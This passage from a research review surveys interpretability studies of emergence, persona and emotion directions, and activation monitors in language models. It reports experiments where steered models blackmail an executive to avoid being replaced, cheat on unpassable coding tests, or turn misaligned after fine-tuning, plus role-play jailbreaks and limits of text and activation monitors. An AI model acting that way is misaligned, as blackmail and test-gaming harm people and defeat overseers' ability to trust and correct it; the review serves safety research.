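- Allow only linear maps such as rotations. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in August 2025 that nobody had found a causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear map. Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, do sometimes store information non-linearly, and the longer paper by Geiger and colleagues therefore leaves the choice of map open.
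- Report the map's complexity along with its accuracy. A simple map with 95% accuracy may be better evidence than a complicated one with 100%, but no accepted rule says how much accuracy a given amount of complexity is worth.
- Test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low.

The last of these seems the most useful for prediction, because it does not require knowing how networks store information. A map that reflects how the network works should carry over to new names, while a lookup table fails on names it lacks. But the result depends on how different the new inputs are, since the same flexible maps did well on new sentences as long as the names were familiar.

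Even a restricted map may not be the only one that works. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same low-level and high-level models can have several valid maps between them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that exact agreement under interventions is not enough to determine where in the network each high-level variable is. This uncertainty may not matter for forecasting the network's output, but it matters to a developer who wants to remove one variable without disturbing the others.

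### When nobody knows the correct description

The benchmark tests whether a score can be used to recognise a correct description that somebody supplies. Finding one is a separate problem, and it can be hard even for a simple machine. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor. They could observe every part of the chip, which engineers had designed in separate modules, but the methods did not recover its high-level organisation.

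A trained network may not have a neat description. The compiled transformer has one because its weights came from a program, whereas training only rewards a network for good outputs. The benchmark's limits come from systems where a nearly perfect description exists, so if the best short description of a language model has an error of 0.2, a researcher can't use those limits to judge whether it is a useful approximation or a mistake.

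The gas simulation also shows that a description can be accurate in one range and wrong in another. At a density of 0.05, in the simulation's units, the ideal gas law had an error of about 0.02. The error rose steadily as the gas became denser and was close to 1 above a density of 0.45. The Van der Waals equation, which allows for the size of the particles and the attraction between them, stayed accurate up to higher densities but failed at about the same density as the ideal gas law. Physicists know why these laws break down and roughly where, but someone who has tested a description of a language model on ordinary conversations has no comparable theory of which other conversations it covers.

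Personas and dispositions raise a further difficulty, because the test requires a list of matching micro interventions. A researcher can raise or lower the score for a direction in activation space by changing the activations. But someone must first decide which changes to the network count as setting a tendency to flatter users to "high". Different choices, such as adding an instruction to the prompt or training the model further, could have different effects on the rest of the model's behavior. "Make the model more flattering" would then be as ambiguous as "raise total cholesterol".

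Researchers can reject a description without knowing the correct one. If a proposed description and its map predict one answer under an intervention and the network reliably gives another, then the description, the map, or both are wrong. Language models suit this test well because researchers can set any activation to any value and repeat the run as often as they like.

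## Measuring emergence inside trained networks

Most of the worked examples so far have at most a few dozen states and rules that somebody wrote down. A trained network has far too many states for a transition matrix, so researchers have measured emergence either in tiny networks or by reducing each component of a large network to a single number.

### Effective information during training

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, measured the effective information (EI) between neighbouring layers of small networks as they trained. They set a layer's activations at random and sorted each neuron's activation into a fixed number of bins. They needed the bins because the networks are deterministic and their activations continuous, so EI could otherwise be infinite.

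For a single connection between neurons that squash their input into the range from 0 to 1, EI is highest at a weight of about 2.72. A much smaller weight hardly affects the next neuron, and a much larger one pushes it close to its maximum almost regardless of the input. The largest weights in a network are therefore not necessarily the most informative. For a whole layer,

EI = sensitivity − degeneracy,

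where sensitivity is the sum of what each connection would transmit on its own, and degeneracy is what gets lost because connections overlap.

Marrow and colleagues trained one set of networks to classify iris flowers and another to recognise handwritten digits. They had to shrink the digit images to 5 × 5 pixels and drop half the digits to make the calculation feasible. EI changed most while the networks' error was falling fastest, and stayed roughly flat once they began to overfit. Layers that the digit network didn't need hardly changed in sensitivity or degeneracy.

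The study shows how EI changes during learning, but not whether a trained network has causal emergence, because it did not group neurons and compare scales. The method also doesn't extend to large networks. With eight bins per neuron, a layer of six neurons has 8⁶ = 262,144 states, and a layer of a hundred would have about 10⁹⁰.

Later work has mostly used measures that don't require listing states. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, tracked Ψ, the synergy criterion from *Reconciling emergences*, in a network of 500 units with fixed random connections. They trained only a small layer, which summarised the units' activity and learned to predict the next step of chaotic systems. Ψ fell for about the first ten passes through the data and then rose for the rest of training. In control networks trained on scrambled targets, it fell in the same way but never recovered.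 The networks with real targets gained about 115 nats (166 bits) more than the controls.

Ψ was negative throughout, though, so the criterion never showed that the summary was emergent. Rajpal and Goodman expected this in such a large network because they corrected for shared information only between pairs of units. They interpret the rise in Ψ as a sign that the summary became a better predictor of its own future and depended less on any single unit.

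### Synergy between attention heads

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for synergy in full-sized language models. Their units were attention heads, which bring information from earlier in the text to the current position. For one model, DeepSeek V2 Lite, they instead used experts, which are sub-networks, only a few of which are active at a time.

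Each model wrote a 100-token answer (tokens are words or pieces of words) to each of 60 prompts, which ranged from correcting a sentence to imagining life under water. At every token, the researchers recorded the length of each head's output vector, √(a₁² + a₂² + …). This gave a series of 100 numbers per head for each prompt.

They then took the heads two at a time and computed

I(both heads now; both heads at the next token).

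An extension of partial information decomposition splits this quantity according to how the two heads carry the information at each moment. The synergy score counts information that the pair carries only jointly at both moments, and the redundancy score counts information that each head carries separately at both. Each head's scores are averages over all pairs that include it. The researchers ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, then subtracted one rank from the other.

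The middle layers ranked as the most synergistic in models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, while early and late layers were mostly redundant. Networks with random weights lacked the pattern. In saved copies of Pythia-1B from many stages of training, the pattern was absent at first and formed gradually, so it comes from learning and not from the architecture alone.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also switched off the heads in order from most to least synergistic. This changed the models' next-token probabilities more than switching them off in random order did. In another test, they added noise to some of the heads and measured the models' accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter of the heads, less when it was in random heads, and least when it was in the redundant heads.

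The last experiment trained only half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with five runs for each choice of heads. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave accuracy about 1.4 standard deviations higher than training a random half, and about 5.0 higher than training the redundant half. These figures compare the gap with the variation between runs, so 5.0 means that the two groups of runs hardly overlapped, but it doesn't show how large the gain in accuracy was. When the model instead learned from worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

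These interventions are good evidence that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but they don't show that the heads matter because of synergy. The random heads came from the whole model, while the synergistic ones were mostly in the middle layers, which might be important for other reasons. A comparison with less synergistic heads from the same layers would help separate the two explanations.

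The synergy score is also hard to interpret. The study defines redundancy by a minimum rule, and under that rule two independent light switches that never move have 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy. Some heads may therefore rank as synergistic because they work independently of the others. Their independence could still explain why disabling them does more damage, since no other head duplicates what they do.

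The calculation included only pairs of heads. In the system of three noisy units described earlier, no pair of units predicts anything about its own next state, so a pairwise search would find no synergy even though parity predicts itself well. Checking larger groups quickly takes much more computation, since a model with 300 heads has 44,850 pairs but about 4.5 million groups of three. Recording only the length of a head's output also discards its direction, which may carry much of the content.

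### Ten agents and a hidden number

The parts of a system can also be whole language models. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1 play a guessing game. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

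Agents who all follow the same strategy usually get stuck. If the target is 125 and all ten agents guess 12, their total of 120 is too low. If they all then guess 13, their total of 130 is too high. The group can win only if the agents differ, for example if five guess 12 and five guess 13.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave only the rules and advice on how to search. The persona prompt also gave each agent a name, a job and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three.

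One emergence test used Ψ, with the group's distance from the target as the macro variable. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% significance level, fewer than expected by chance. The evidence comes from pooling the groups, whose typical score was higher than that of shuffled data under all three prompts. Another test was whether pairs of agents had synergistic information about their joint next guesses, and 32% of groups passed.

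The pairwise result depends heavily on the analysis. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three bins instead of two, the prompts that passed changed with the method of removing trends that have nothing to do with coordination:

| Trend removed | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift in each agent's guesses | p = 0.0004 | p = 0.000003 | p = 0.991 |
| Behaviour of simple agents that search alone | p = 0.999 | p = 0.896 | p = 0.025 |

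Riedl considers the second method stricter and concludes that only the instruction to think about others produced coordination beyond what independent searchers would show. That instruction also had the clearest effect on a measure of alignment. With it, the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error, while they predicted almost nothing under the other two prompts. But the three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best pair, so the group had become more predictable without any sign of synergy among three agents.

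Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups did better when they had both (interaction β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Riedl interprets redundancy as agreement on the goal and synergy as a division of labour, and groups of people also seem to need both. The link to performance is still tentative, because an analysis of whether the third prompt raised success by raising synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). Synergy and success also develop together during a game, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

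### Belief states

In all these studies, the researchers had to choose the macro variable or search for it. For some training data, researchers can use theory to work out what the macro variable should be before looking inside the network.

Suppose a source prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle. An observer who doesn't know the position gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the next digit is 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The observer now believes with probability 2/3 that a random digit comes next, and with probability 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. In general, if b(i) is the present belief in state i, the belief in state j after seeing x is

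b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) P(x, j | i) / P(x),

where P(x, j | i) is the probability that state i prints x and moves to j.

If the digit after the 1 is a 0, the observer thinks the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. A 0 and a 1 were also equally likely at the start, but now the next digit will reveal the source's exact position, which one digit could not do then. A good predictor has to remember this difference in belief even though it doesn't change the odds for the next digit.

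In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested whether transformers keep track of such beliefs. They trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states, for which the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64 activations to the calculated beliefs reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which text, the map sent every text to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted on 20% of the texts also worked on the rest.

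Another process generates two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched the distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

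A belief state is a macroscale description of the text that keeps everything relevant to predicting what follows. Shai and colleagues note that the belief states that keep recurring correspond to the causal states of the process's ε-machine. Their linear map shows only that information about the belief states is present in the network. They did not test whether the network uses that information to make its predictions.

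In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues worked out how a small transformer builds these beliefs. The formula above updates a belief one symbol at a time, but an attention head processes all earlier symbols at once. Their theory therefore predicts that the head starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol, with less weight on more distant ones. For one process, the predicted weight is multiplied by 0.55 with each step back, and the trained network's attention closely followed this pattern. The summed corrections form a different fractal, which the next part of the network turns into the correct one.

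In a follow-up, *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes, each with three dimensions, into one source. They gave every combination of the processes' outputs its own token, so nothing in the data labelled the parts. A belief about the whole system varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. The networks' activations settled into about 10 dimensions, even when the networks had room for all 242.

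The researchers then made the parts depend on one another in a way that separate beliefs about each part can't capture. Early in training, the networks still represented the parts separately, which made their predictions less accurate, and they added dimensions only gradually. Transformers therefore seem biased at first toward a simple coarse description, even when a finer one would predict better.

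This is stronger evidence for a macro variable than a pattern someone finds after searching, because the theory could have failed. But the researchers knew the hidden states because they had designed them. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind human language, and Shai, Marzen and colleagues expect its belief states to need more dimensions than a language model has, so the model would have to compress them in some unknown way.

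### What counts as emergence in a language model

Many AI researchers use "emergence" to mean something else. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and the trend among small models doesn't predict it. In an often-cited example, accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

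Some of these jumps depend on how answers are scored. Suppose an answer counts only when all three of its digits are right, and each digit is right independently of the others. Raising the accuracy per digit from 50% to 70% to 90% then raises the score from 13% to 34% to 73%. A follow-up study found that several abilities improved smoothly under more gradual scoring, though others have questioned how general this is.

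Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to calling a jump in performance "emergence" even when the jump is real. They argue that emergence in physics means that a simpler description of a system becomes possible, which doesn't require a sudden change. A claim of emergence in a language model should therefore identify coarse-grained variables inside the network as well as a gain in performance.

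They also distinguish language models from systems such as crystals, whose properties arise from simple parts that nobody adjusted for the purpose. Training adjusts every weight in a network to improve performance, so "learning" may be enough to explain a new ability. Evidence about internal organisation therefore matters more, because behaviour alone doesn't show whether the network learned a compact solution or a vast collection of special cases.

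Riedl and Rosas also reject sudden gains as the criterion for emergence. They would instead call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This makes claims of emergence testable, but they acknowledge that the answer depends on the choice of parts. By their standard, the pairwise scores for attention heads are also incomplete evidence, because the scores concern the heads' future activity rather than whether the model's answer is right.

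The two proposals can disagree about the same network. Belief states fit Krakauer and colleagues' requirement well, since a few numbers replace a long text, but a separate neuron could in principle carry each number without any synergy. Conversely, synergy between two heads doesn't guarantee that a simpler description of the network exists. Riedl and Rosas suggest a link between synergy and sudden gains. Some networks memorise their training data and only much later begin to generalise, and Riedl and Rosas predict that synergy will rise sharply when they do.

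### Links to safety-relevant behaviour

The outcomes measured in this section's studies were classification, next-token prediction, mathematics and a guessing game. None of the studies measured deception, harmful answers or any other behaviour of direct concern for safety. The reinforcement learning result suggests that synergy scores could help locate where training changes a model most effectively, but none of the studies tested this on a harmful trait.

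The scores would also need to be more specific. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues average over 60 ordinary prompts to get one ranking of heads per model, which can't show which of the model's answers will be harmful. They point out that the same mathematics can give a separate value for each token. A researcher could compute those values for honest and deceptive answers and test whether the values distinguish the two better than a simple direction in the activations does.

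## Experiments on directions and features inside language models

A direction turns a layer's activations into a single score. Researchers can use this score to predict a language model's behaviour, or change the score to influence that behaviour. They have extracted directions for traits such as malice, for emotions such as desperation, and for how closely a model keeps to its usual character. The scores predict some harmful behaviour, and changing them often changes the behaviour. It is less clear how much the scores add to what someone could learn by reading the model's text.

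### Extracting and using a direction

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The researcher collects answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and subtracts one group's average activations from the other's:

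v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it.

Suppose a layer had only two neurons, with average activations of 3 and 1 in flattering answers and 1 and 2 in plain ones. Subtracting the plain averages from the flattering ones gives the direction (2, −1). An answer with activations of 2 and 1 scores 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. The average flattering answer scores 5 and the average plain one scores 0, so this answer's score is closer to the flattering average.

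To steer the model, a researcher adds a multiple of the direction while the model is writing:

new activations = old activations + αv.

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it, without changing the model's weights. In *PERSONA* (2026), ratings of personality traits in a model's answers rose steadily with α, except for traits such as dependability, which the model already showed so strongly that their ratings had little room to rise.

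The subtraction picks up every average difference between the two groups. If the flattering answers are also longer, the direction partly measures length and will give misleading scores to long answers that aren't flattering. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that some very accurate probes (classifiers trained on activations) rely on the format of the task. It also describes an earlier experiment in which researchers deleted the information a probe had found and measured the damage to the model's performance. The probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of how much that performance depended on the information.

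### Persona features in GPT-4o

Sparse autoencoders find directions without anyone naming a trait first. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) defines one as an encoder that turns the activations h into a list of numbers z₁, z₂, …, none of them negative, and a decoder that rebuilds the activations from them:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training favours accurate reconstruction with most of the z's at zero. Each d is a direction, usually called a feature, and researchers infer what it represents from the texts on which its z is highest.

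In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied this method to GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on insecure code or on bad advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. The fine-tuned models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

Wang and colleagues used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, picked 1,000 features whose activity had risen, and steered the original model with each one. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models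 suppressed their bad answers.

The rise in this feature also separated misaligned from aligned models without error across the types of training data examined. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the feature rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions. Misaligned answers appeared only with at least 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored 0% on the main test, although other tests found more deception.

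This is good evidence that a feature can give an earlier warning than one test of a model's answers. It doesn't show that the feature works better than every way of reading text, since someone checking the training data might have found the bad 5% directly. Wang and colleagues also chose the feature because it rose in misaligned models and could produce misalignment, so its perfect record comes partly from the cases used to select it. They acknowledge that the task was fairly easy because they already knew which misbehaviour to look for.

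An auditor who doesn't know what to look for would have more features to sift through. Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of their search using only the fine-tuning data, and the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 that rose most. But *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) classified the features that changed most in several other models and found that most had nothing to do with alignment. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in all the models, along with many features for things like sentence structure.

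A single feature also doesn't account for all the harm. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire produced factual errors. Each misaligned model had its own mix of bad behaviours, and none of these mixes matched the effect of any single feature.

### Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) used Runjin Chen and colleagues' procedure to extract an "evil" direction, then measured how far fine-tuning shifted the model along it. Training data that caused a larger shift also made the model's answers more evil, and answers written by an evil character caused a larger shift than incorrect advice did. However, this shift can only be measured after fine-tuning, when the model's answers can also be tested.

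*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted a set of persona directions before fine-tuning any misaligned model. It then used interventions, with random directions as controls, to test whether those directions were necessary and sufficient for misalignment. Because the directions were extracted in advance, they could not have been chosen by searching a misaligned model until something fitted.

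Developers would most like to know how a dataset will affect a model before they train on it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict this mainly from text. A language model read each dataset and rated how strongly and broadly the data pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with how often each failure had appeared in earlier experiments and how often the target model already chose bad answers.

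They tested the forecasts on new datasets and on five models stronger than those used to build the forecaster. The forecasts had an AUROC of 0.801. AUROC is the chance that a random case where the failure appeared gets a higher score than a random case where it didn't. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect forecasts would give 1. Leading language models asked directly for a forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

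The forecaster relied heavily on the rating of breadth, a coarse variable that comes from reading the data rather than from activations. It predicted answers to multiple-choice questions. When Chen, Lee and colleagues used the forecasts to filter training data, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. They did not run persona vectors on the same benchmark, so these results don't show which method forecasts better. Reading the data has the advantage of working for models whose activations are secret.

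### The Assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the range of characters that Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B can play. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and pirate, and averaged the activations for each role. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The dimension that accounted for the most variation ran from fantastical characters such as bards to roles such as reviewer. The roles' positions along it were similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

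The Assistant axis is a model's average activations when it answers as itself, minus its average activations across the roles. Steering models away from the Assistant end made them more likely to claim a human name or a birthplace.

To test the axis as a predictor, Lu and colleagues generated 2,750 opening exchanges, each with a role and an unrelated question, and followed each one with 440 harmful requests in turn. The axis score of the opening answer correlated with the share of requests that got a harmful answer (r = 0.39 to 0.52), accounting for 15% to 27% of the variation in that share. Opening answers near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. At the other end, the score is little help in identifying which character has replaced the Assistant. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers, which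 a reader could have predicted from the prompt.

Lu and colleagues also used a small embedding model, which turns a message into numbers that represent its meaning, to predict the next answer's score on the axis. The user's latest message alone explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in that score. They didn't test whether the same embeddings predict harmful answers as well as the axis does, which would have been a fairer comparison.

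The axis is more impressive as a means of control. Lu and colleagues set a floor τ for the score and corrected the activations only when the score fell below it:

h ← h − v × min(score − τ, 0), where v has length 1.

A floor of 5 raises a score of 2 to 5 and leaves a score of 7 unchanged. They tested this on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character willing to help with harmful requests, which succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time without the floor. In Qwen and Llama, the floor cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and the height of the floor using these same results, so the reduction may be smaller on new jailbreaks.

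### Emotion concepts in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 171 emotions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion without naming it. They then averaged the model's activations on each emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main patterns that also appeared in neutral text. The activations' scores along these directions changed when a user reported a different dose of a painkiller in an otherwise identical message, so the directions reflect more than emotional words.

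They then steered the model in two tests of misbehaviour. In one, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The other is a coding task with a test that no honest solution can pass. The steering strength was 5% of the typical activation size.

| Steering | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the coding task |
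|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from desperation and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the final version recognised such scenarios as tests so readily that it never blackmailed anyone.

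These experiments give clearer evidence that directions influence a model's behavior than that they predict it. However, Sofroniew and colleagues compared six versions of the blackmail prompt, running each 50 times. The "desperate" score tended to be higher for versions that led to more blackmail, even when measured before the model had written anything. Six prompts are too few to show how well the score would predict behavior in other settings.

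Sofroniew and colleagues' test of preferences is more convincing. The model chose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and they correlated each emotion's score on an activity with how often the model preferred it. They then steered the model with 35 of the emotions. The emotions with the strongest correlations also changed the preferences most (r = 0.85), so in this case the observed correlations predicted the effects of intervening well.

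Sofroniew and colleagues also describe a transcript in which steering towards desperation led the model to cheat without any sign of emotion in its text. A monitor reading the text might therefore miss the desperation, but it could still catch the cheating, because the model wrote out its plan to use a formula that worked only for certain inputs. In a case like this, the direction could help explain the cheating but wouldn't be needed to detect it.

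Some of the effects were irregular. Blackmail peaked at a moderate level of anger and fell at higher levels, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and had nothing left to threaten. A developer who tracked only the blackmail rate could therefore mistake a more destructive model for a safer one. Steering towards happiness and steering towards sadness both reduced blackmail, while reducing nervousness increased it.

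The emotion scores also mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, rather than a lasting mood. That emotion can belong to the assistant, the user or a character in a story. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that the directions influence the model's output without the changes in attention, decision speed and motivation that define emotion in animals. This objection is to the word "emotion", and a score can predict blackmail even if that word is wrong.

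### When steering goes wrong

Steering a model towards a trait doesn't always produce more of it. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) describes an attempt to build AI copies of real people, in which steering a trait up lowered the base model's score for that trait on a personality questionnaire. The training error and routine checks of the output did not reveal the problem. Adding the direction made for a particular person didn't help the model predict that person's speech.

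A steered model's answers can differ from its actions. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered models playing strategic games and had another language model rate their answers. The ratings diverged from the models' actual moves, particularly for forgiveness. Many experiments rely on a language model to judge whether steering succeeded, and they could miss such a gap.

*Persona Non Grata* (2026) gave models the same personas by prompting and by steering, and the personas' safety rankings differed between the two methods. In one model, the direction for conscientiousness pointed partly away from the direction for refusing harmful requests, so steering the model to be conscientious also made it less likely to refuse them.

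Directions can also interfere with each other when researchers combine them. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure couldn't extract a direction for some traits, though one of these directions could be recovered from a related, fine-tuned model. It is still unknown whether a full set of directions carries over to other models or survives further training.

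### Comparisons with single neurons and with text

Evidence that directions predict better than single neurons is mostly indirect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes some neurons that respond to a recognisable concept, such as French text. Switching off one French neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. Other neurons respond to several unrelated phrases, and adding up the activations of a few can remove the ambiguity. The sum of three neurons' activations identified one compound word almost perfectly.

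Sycophancy seems to be spread more widely. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trained probes to detect it in two Gemma 2 models. The probe that read the activations directly spread small weights across a great many of them, with no large weights. A probe that read sparse autoencoder features relied on a handful of features, which made it easier to interpret but less accurate. The best predictor therefore pooled many weak signals, much as the number of neurons firing in Hoel's two groups of ten is more reliable than any single neuron.

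A fair comparison with text is harder to set up because anyone with a model's weights and the full text can recompute its activations. The activations therefore contain no information that the text and weights together lack, though they can make that information easier to extract.

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) compared monitors that used a model's original activations with monitors that used the activations the same model produced when it reread the exchange in an altered form. Four models read forum posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly, along with a hint about the user's preferred verdict. The monitors then had to tell whether the hint had changed the model's answer.

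| What the monitor used | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer when asked, without extra training | 0.64–0.80 |
| How much more probable the chosen answer was than the other | 0.92–0.96 |
| Activations from a paraphrase | 0.87–0.91 |
| Activations from the same text in a different layout | 0.95–0.97 |
| Activations from the same text with an added instruction | 0.95–0.97 |
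| Original activations | 0.96–0.98 |

The original activations did best for every model, but their lead over the strongest alternative was at most 0.014. The lead was often larger for posts where rewording changed whether the hint mattered. On those posts, the simple comparison of answer probabilities did much worse, and its AUROC fell by as much as 0.275.

All the trained monitors in this experiment used the target model's activations in some form, so none of them relied on the text alone. Oldfield and colleagues cite other studies that compared activation-based monitors with text-only ones and found no consistent gain from activations. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), however, reports a preliminary test in which probes detected harmful prompts better than GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini. The probes had learned from labelled examples, while the three language models had only a written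 instruction, which may account for the difference.

A better argument for probes is that they take little compute. A model computes its activations anyway, so reading a score from them adds very little work, while a second language model has to process the whole conversation again. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and systems in which a probe selects conversations for a review that takes more compute. The coarse variable is useful here because it saves compute, even if a slower method could match its predictions.

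A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites evidence that a probe can have an AUROC of 0.998 without identifying malicious content. It also cites a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 whose warnings could make an AI agent less successful when they led to an intervention.

### Top-down and bottom-up research

Most of the work in this section uses representation engineering, a top-down approach in which researchers start with a trait and look for a pattern across many neurons that represents it. Bottom-up researchers instead try to reverse-engineer a network by finding the circuits of neurons or features that carry out each step of a calculation. Sparse autoencoders came from bottom-up research, although Wang and colleagues used them to find something as broad as a persona.

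In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue for the top-down approach, noting that meteorologists don't follow every molecule and psychologists don't explain behaviour neuron by neuron. A large model has terabytes of weights, which it wouldn't need if a paragraph could capture what it does, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out almost everything.

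They also point to disappointing results from the bottom-up programme. Researchers thought they had found the meaning of a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished in a different set of sentences. Google DeepMind spent months identifying the parts of its Chinchilla model that handled one task, but those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. The company later found that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

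Directions share some of these weaknesses, since they too can depend on the data and the format. Hendrycks and Hiscott warn that compressing a model loses the edge cases, where many of the risks are. This is a serious objection to explaining a model completely in one paragraph, and an even stronger objection to describing it with a single score.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the bottom-up aim as turning a network's calculations into algorithms that people can understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) argues that this is possible because networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. If so, the main benefit would be in untested situations, because someone who understood the mechanism could work out where a direction will fail, as physicists can work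 out where the ideal gas law fails.

Knowing about the parts may also help researchers choose better coarse variables. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary result that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour.

The main bottom-up teams have since moved partway towards top-down work. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems. Their opening example was top-down work at Anthropic, where researchers had steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware of being tested.

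Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on near-term safety work and studies models at several levels of abstraction. One reason is that reading a model's text may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

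This could strengthen the case for activations, but existing comparisons don't settle it. Oldfield and colleagues switched off written reasoning in their experiment, and the original activations still helped only slightly. However, their models gave one-word verdicts on short posts, and activations may help a monitor more when a model plans a long task without writing the plan down.

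## Training experiments on personas

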